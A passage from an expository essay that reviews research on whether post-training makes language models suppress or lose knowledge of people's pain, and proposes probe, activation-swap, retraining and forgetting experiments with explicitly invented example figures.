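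Ferrara also qualifies Tagliabue and colleagues' finding that the pain direction responds to harm aimed at the model and not to the user's suffering. He aimed 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker and the user, and rebuilt the direction at every layer. In some early and middle layers, harm to the assistant scored highest, most clearly in Qwen 32B. At the last layer of all three models he tested, harm to either the coworker or the user scored highest. A researcher who reads only one layer could therefore conclude that a model registers other people's pain or that it doesn't, depending on the layer.

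### Content that a model can put into words

Much of what a probe can decode may never influence what the model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for content that a model is in a position to express. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures the average effect of each activation pattern, across many contexts, on what the model later writes. A pattern that tends to make the model write about the sea counts as a representation of the sea that the model is "poised to verbalize", even if the model is writing about something else.

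Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss this research from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They describe the reportable content as lying within a band of intermediate layers. Laubrock reports that Gurnee and colleagues also found that post-training shapes what this band contains.

If a probe detects the woman's pain in the tuned model's activations for the kettle account, the lens could distinguish two cases that the probe can't. If the lens also shows "pain" or "back" among the content that the tuned model could express, the bland reply reflects a later choice of words. If these concepts appear in the base model's expressible content but not in the tuned model's, the information would still be in the activations, but outside the part that the model can readily express.

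### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

Researchers can find where information stops, but this doesn't explain why training would leave it there. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied what happens to information that a model learned in pretraining when post-training no longer rewards its use. They trained small networks on artificial sequences produced by a process with two hidden parts. Predicting the next token required both parts, but the later reward depended on only one. This let them calculate exactly which information doesn't affect the reward, which nobody can do for accounts of illness.

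They asked whether the ignored information was still decodable, whether the model's decisions still depended on it, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for. To test whether decisions depended on it, they swapped sequences that differ only in the ignored part and checked whether the decision changed. Information is erased if it is no longer decodable, rerouted if it is decodable but decisions no longer depend on it, and rescaled if it is decodable and still affects decisions but accounts for less of the variation.

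Training on example answers mostly reduced the ignored information's influence on decisions rather than erasing it. The part that helps predict the next token remained 98% as decodable as before, while the ignored information's effect on decisions fell to 15% of its original level. Erasing information took ten times as much training and strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weights that training doesn't maintain. Even then, this removed only information that was unnecessary for both earning the reward and predicting the next token. Open language models similarly represented information that they didn't use.

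Reinforcement learning had different effects depending on whether it included an anchor, a penalty on KL divergence from the model as it was before this training. With an anchor, the best possible policy is

*p*<sub>tuned</sub>(reply) ∝ *p*<sub>before</sub>(reply) × e<sup>reward/β</sup>

where β is the strength of the anchor. If two replies earn the same reward, the second factor is the same for both and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was. Suppose a model is four times as likely to answer the kettle account with "It sounds painful to bend" as with "You sound busy". If the raters like both equally, it will still be four times as likely after training. If they give the second reply one more point and β is 0.5, its probability grows by an extra factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, and it becomes almost twice as likely as the first.

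An anchor therefore protects plain speech about pain only where raters have no preference against it. Without an anchor, training in these artificial worlds often settled on one of several equally good answers regardless of the ignored information, which remained decodable. Li and colleagues note that most current reinforcement learning recipes omit the anchor. If this carries over to assistants, their uniform replies to people in pain could arise from raters' indifference to testimony, without any hostility to it. However, the artificial sequences differ greatly from forum posts, and real post-training mixes several methods.

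### The same experiment with testimony

None of these studies used first-person accounts of human suffering. An experiment that did would need to ask the model a question with a known answer. The researcher could collect a few hundred letters that don't name the cause of the writer's habits, half from people with lasting back pain and half from people whose habits have another cause, such as the woman who is losing her hearing. After each letter, the model would say whether moving hurts the writer.

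Base and tuned models receive the same plain prompt, in several wordings, with the two answers in both orders. The researcher leaves out any model that gives little probability to either answer word. (Laubrock's limit was 30% for the two together.) As a control, the models also judge something unrelated to pain that is about equally hard to infer, such as whether the writer lives alone. With invented d′ values, the results could look like this:

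| Model | New probe at the letter | New probe at the last position | Answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | (comparison) |
| Tuned A | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2, but "no" to 95% of letters | Caution about saying "yes" |
| Tuned B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | The readout has changed |
| Tuned C | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Information is lost between letter and answer |
| Tuned D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | The letter's representation contains less |

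Models B, C and D would look the same to a user. For model B, joining layers and swapping activations could show where the readout changed.

Copying the base model's activations for the letter into model D can supply the content that the test is meant to detect. If the answers improve, that shows model D can use this information, but not that it already had it. A fairer test is the opposite swap, in which the base model receives the tuned model's activations for the letter and answers with its own upper layers. If it answers as well as before, those activations must contain the information it needs. If it fails, the activations may lack that information or hold it in a form that the base model can't use, as in many of Du and colleagues' swaps. The researcher should make the swap at several layers, since by the middle of the network the later positions already hold much of the relevant information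 from the letter.

A yes-or-no question also tests a different readout from the one an assistant uses when it writes freely, so a model could reliably answer "yes" and still never mention a bad day after a good one. To test this, the researcher can start the tuned model's reply with "After a day like that, you are probably" and compare the probabilities of "worse" and "better" as the next word. The opening must be identical after both kinds of letter, so that the researcher can measure how much more the model favours "worse" after a letter from someone with back pain than after the other kind. The same swaps then show whether the positions after the letter account for a difference between the base and tuned models. If no swap or new probe recovers the detail, the tuned model may have lost it, and how quickly it relearns the detail is then better evidence.

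## Testing for real loss: retraining and forgetting

If prompts, probes and swaps all fail to bring a detail back, a researcher can still train the tuned model briefly and see how fast the detail returns. But fast progress may come from the new examples rather than from knowledge the model had kept, as it may have with Eeyore, a simulated patient trained on conversations about depression.

### Training on one illness and testing on others

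In the retraining test, researchers train the model on accounts of some experiences and score it on accounts of others as well. They might train it on 200 accounts of arthritis, then score it on new arthritis accounts and on accounts of trigeminal neuralgia, stammering and bereavement. A model can't learn from accounts of arthritis that a man with neuralgia may stop shaving half his face. If that detail comes back after retraining, the model probably still had it after safety tuning.

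Three models go through the same training: the tuned model, its base model, and a control that has never read such accounts. The best control is a model trained from scratch on the same text with first-person accounts of suffering filtered out. The table gives invented percentages of continuations that contain an accurate detail the opening did not supply, with two possible results for the tuned model:

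| Model | Arthritis, before | Arthritis, after | Other topics, before | Other topics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 34 | 28 | 29 |
| Tuned A | 8 | 32 | 7 | 26 |
| Tuned B | 8 | 25 | 7 | 12 |
| Control | 3 | 22 | 3 | 8 |

Both tuned models and the control improve by 17 to 24 points on arthritis, the trained topic, so scores there are weak evidence of what a model already knew. On the other topics, model A gains 19 points, while model B and the control each gain 5. The control improves because accounts of different troubles share details such as cancelled plans and good days followed by bad ones. Only a gain beyond those 5 points is evidence of retained knowledge. Model A's gain exceeds the control's by 14 points, which is two thirds of the 21 points that separated it from the base model. Model B does no better than the control, so this training uncovered no retained knowledge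 in it.

The base model hardly changes on the other topics, which suggests that the training didn't just make every model better at writing letters. Ferrara's adapters, which learned to name the internal states from their training and almost no others, behaved like model B.

The control should also go through the same post-training as the tuned model, or it may learn at a different speed for reasons unrelated to pain. The researcher should score all the models after training on 10, 50 and 200 accounts, because a model with hidden knowledge should improve early.

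### Measuring help in bits

The number of accounts is a crude measure of help. Some accounts are ten times as long as others, and a role prompt contains no accounts at all. A common unit comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on it. When the program can use a model, this becomes

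C(task, target | model) = min { length of program : score of program with the model ≥ target }

The program contains whatever the researcher adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or extra weights. It doesn't include the model or standard software. The researcher compresses prompts and examples using the model's own predictions. A text to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so text that the model already predicts well adds few bits.

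This gives the superficial alignment hypothesis a more exact meaning: many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one with a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, rather than setting a fixed cutoff for "short" or for a good score.

They tested school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and instruction following. Without help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A 4,358-bit program raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The shortest useful programs were prompts, longer ones trained the model on a few examples, and the longest added new weights.

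Post-training greatly reduced the help that models needed. The table gives the approximate program size at which scores stopped improving much:

| Model and task | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 625 kilobytes | 1.25 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction following | 3.1 megabytes | 1.25 kilobytes |
| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes | 1.25 kilobytes |

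The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's in mathematics going from 58.4% to 82.8%. When Olmo 3 7B had random weights instead of pretrained ones, no program raised its mathematics score above 1.1%. Pretraining therefore made good scores possible, while post-training made them easy to reach.

The sizes are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. SmolLM3's 6.2 gigabytes is about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, so the program in effect replaces the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also point out that both models' post-training included training data for these two tasks, which may explain part of the reduction.

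They also object to the test used by Chen and colleagues, who called knowledge superficial only if a new last layer could reproduce its effect. Training that layer alone gave longer programs and lower scores than their other methods. When a new last layer fails to improve an answer, the base model may still contain what the answer requires.

For accounts of pain, program length limits how much content the researcher can have supplied. The prompt "Answer as a woman who has had back pain for nine years." has 55 characters, or 440 bits before compression, which leaves room for a fact or two about back pain. If this prompt brings back dozens of different details across forty generated letters, most of those details must have come from the model. A prompt containing a page of someone's own writing might have 16,000 bits, enough to supply much of the content.

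The measure can't put a similar limit on what tuning removes. A one-line program that sets every weight to zero destroys everything the model learned. So the finding that post-training adds little information doesn't show that it leaves what the model had already learned intact.

### When more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) had challenged the hypothesis earlier, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Scores followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in examples multiplied the score by roughly the same factor. Style and formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

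They also compared two ways of training Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. The model solved 14.7% of school mathematics problems after training on general examples from LIMA, and 46.5% after training on mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons. Good prose could mislead a judge of pain accounts in the same way.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes a target score, and that the last few points may require far more information than the first fifty. The larger Olmo 3 model reached 72.2% with 545 bytes and 78.4% with about 151 kilobytes, and even their largest programs hardly improved on that. Both sets of results can therefore be right. If the same pattern holds for testimony, a short prompt might bring back the common experiences of an illness, while the rarer ones would take much more training.

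Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether models can take in new knowledge after pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of Llama 3 8B ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question and one that needed a further step of reasoning. One model was the plain base model, and the other had first trained on multi-step questions. Both then trained on the events:

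| Correct answers | Direct, before | Direct, after | Further step, before | Further step, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| Model with reasoning training | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb new facts. The final scores support this less well than they seem to, because the reasoning-trained model started higher. It gained 49 and 28 points, against 57 and 25 for the base model. Both models learned a lot from brief training, so a retraining test needs to compare a model's gains with those of a control.

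The researchers left out the official assistant version of Llama 3 because it tended to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, and removing this habit through training damaged its behaviour in other ways. A guarded assistant may likewise be slow to relearn from testimony because of its habit of refusing, even if it has kept what it learned about suffering. Slow recovery is therefore weaker evidence that a model has lost this knowledge than fast recovery is that it has kept it.

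### Tuning on peer support

*Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used training data closer to testimony. The researchers trained three small tuned models on mental health advice that Reddit users had given each other. They chose posts that asked for support and had at least three comments, using 3,118 for training and 668 for testing. GPT-4.1 merged the comments on each post into one answer for the models to imitate. In a second round, the models also learned to prefer these answers to deliberately poor ones.

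The main measure, strategy alignment, is the share of a model's recommendations that match what the community advised. Another language model splits each answer into separate recommendations. A recommendation counts as aligned if it closely resembles advice from the merged answers to similar posts.

| Model | Before | After example answers | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30% | 47% | 48% |
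| Gemma 4 E4B | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| MediPhi, a medical model | 46% | 48% | 47% |

The two general models improved by more than half in relative terms, while MediPhi's small gains were not statistically significant. No model scored above 50%. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the variety of peer support may limit how predictable it is. Scoring a second group of Reddit users on the same posts would help show how much room for improvement remains.

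The results don't show whether the training recovered old knowledge or taught new advice, because the comparison includes no base models and the test posts come from the same communities as the training posts. Researchers could use the same data for a proper retraining test by leaving out all the posts about trauma, training on the rest and testing on trauma. They would need several models, because effects varied widely between models. After training on example answers, alignment on trauma posts rose by 90% in Gemma and 16% in Qwen. On posts about compulsive disorders, it rose by 20% in Gemma and 340% in Qwen.

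Strategy alignment also measures only part of what people offer each other. A comment such as "I sat in the car park for an hour too" scores nothing because it contains no advice, though it may be the one that helps. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss personal stories and emotional support. The models also never saw the comments themselves, only GPT-4.1's summaries. Alignment can rise while other aspects of the answers get worse. After both rounds, Gemma's alignment on trauma posts had doubled, but on a separate measure the topics of its answers were about a third less similar to those of the merged answers.

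### Questions that models stop answering correctly

More direct evidence of loss comes from questions that a model answers correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counts these questions individually, because a model that forgets 12 answers and learns 12 others has the same average score as before.

Some of the apparent losses are lucky guesses that didn't recur. The study estimates their number and subtracts it:

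forgetting = share right before and wrong after − [(1 − *a*<sub>before</sub>) / (*k* − 1)] × (1 − *a*<sub>after</sub>)

Here *a* is the share of correct answers and *k* is the number of options per question. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly both before and after tuning, and 12% of its answers change from right to wrong. Guessing produces three wrong answers for every right one on average, so 30% wrong answers imply about 10% lucky ones. Of those lucky answers, 30% would be wrong the second time, or 3% of all questions. Subtracting this from 12% gives a corrected figure for forgetting of 9%.

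The table shows the range across models for each type of training. Gains are questions that a model answered wrong before the training and right after it, with a similar correction.

| Type of training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
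| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

The researchers think training barely changed the model with the lowest figure, 1.3%, so that figure gives a rough idea of the noise. Most of the other models forgot clearly more. Within most model families, larger models forgot less.

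The losses also depended on the subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning led to losses on 25.3% of the questions on "culture" and 20.6% of those on "knowledge", but only 5.9% of those on science and technology. The science and technology group includes anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, so the model retained textbook facts about illness fairly well. The "culture" group is less about human experience than its name suggests, since it consists of questions about sports and film recommendations. The "knowledge" group includes counting objects and reading comprehension.

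Even a corrected forgetting figure may count hidden knowledge as lost. The researchers say that a model may fail to give an answer it still has, and they found examples in the transcripts. Some models trained on code gave a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a program. The model with 21.4% forgetting often ignored the instructions and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. The researchers also tried averaging a tuned model's weights with those of its earlier version, but this did not reliably reduce forgetting. One averaged model repeated words and often never reached an answer.

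Retraining could help distinguish these cases. A researcher could take the film questions that a model stopped answering correctly, train the model on half of them and test it on the other half. If accuracy also recovered on the untrained half, most of the apparent forgetting was probably a failure to retrieve information the model still contained.

### Worse predictions on ordinary text

Tuned models also get worse at predicting text unrelated to quizzes. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured this on about 80 million words from web pages, code, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. It reports perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

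| Model | Base | Tuned | Larger base model (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 9.86 | 13.91 | 8.77 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 9.80 | 12.76 | 8.76 |

For Llama 2, tuning raised perplexity almost four times as much as using the larger model lowered it. None of the six sources is a collection of personal accounts, so these figures give an idea of how much loss on neutral text researchers may have to subtract when they test models on such accounts.

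Tjuatja and Neubig then searched for kinds of words that one model predicts clearly better than the other. They found 26 for the Llama 2 pair, and the tuned model did better on 17 of them, including several features of narrative style. Llama's base model was better at things like archival formatting and naming sources. In both families, the tuned models were better at conversational phrases. So a model can get worse on average and still improve at some language people use to tell a story.

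Higher perplexity can also come from overconfidence. In the earlier invented example, the tuned model gave "challenging" 90%, "tiring" 8% and "hell" 2%. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to total 100% gives 69%, 21% and 10%. The words stay in the same order, but an account that uses "hell" now raises perplexity much less. Researchers can find the best adjustment of this kind on neutral text and apply it to the accounts. If most of the extra loss disappears, it came mainly from the model giving too much probability to its first choice.

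### What factual quizzes leave out

A quiz with one right answer per question doesn't measure whether a model still describes the range of experiences people have with the same illness. Suppose that of 100 people with trigeminal neuralgia, 60 write about cold wind, 30 about brushing their teeth and four about no longer kissing their children goodnight. A tuned model that wrote about the wind in every continuation could still answer every question about triggers correctly, so the quiz would show no forgetting even though the model had stopped writing about the other experiences.

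Quizzes also miss changes in tone, because each answer is a single letter. A model could lose the ability to write as someone who is bored by her illness or jokes about it without its score changing.

Tests most easily miss a loss of knowledge about rare experiences. If tuning lowers the probability of a detail from 2% to 0.1%, the model's most likely answer stays the same, and so does any score based on that answer. Benchmark writers also need questions with agreed answers, so they tend to ask about what is typical of an illness.

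Researchers could instead apply the item-by-item count to details from real accounts. They would list several hundred details and record which ones appear in 500 continuations from the base model and which appear in 500 from the tuned model. This count needs its own correction for chance. A detail that a model produces in 0.2% of continuations appears in about 63% of batches of 500. About 23% of details this rare would therefore appear in one batch and be missing from the next, even if the model hadn't changed. To correct for this, researchers should count the losses between two base-model batches and subtract them from the losses between the base and tuned models.

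The tuned model would then train on the arthritis accounts and write another 500 continuations. If toothbrushes reappear in the continuations but the goodnight kiss doesn't, even in much larger batches, the model has probably kept what it learned about the common experience of neuralgia and lost what it learned about a rarer one.
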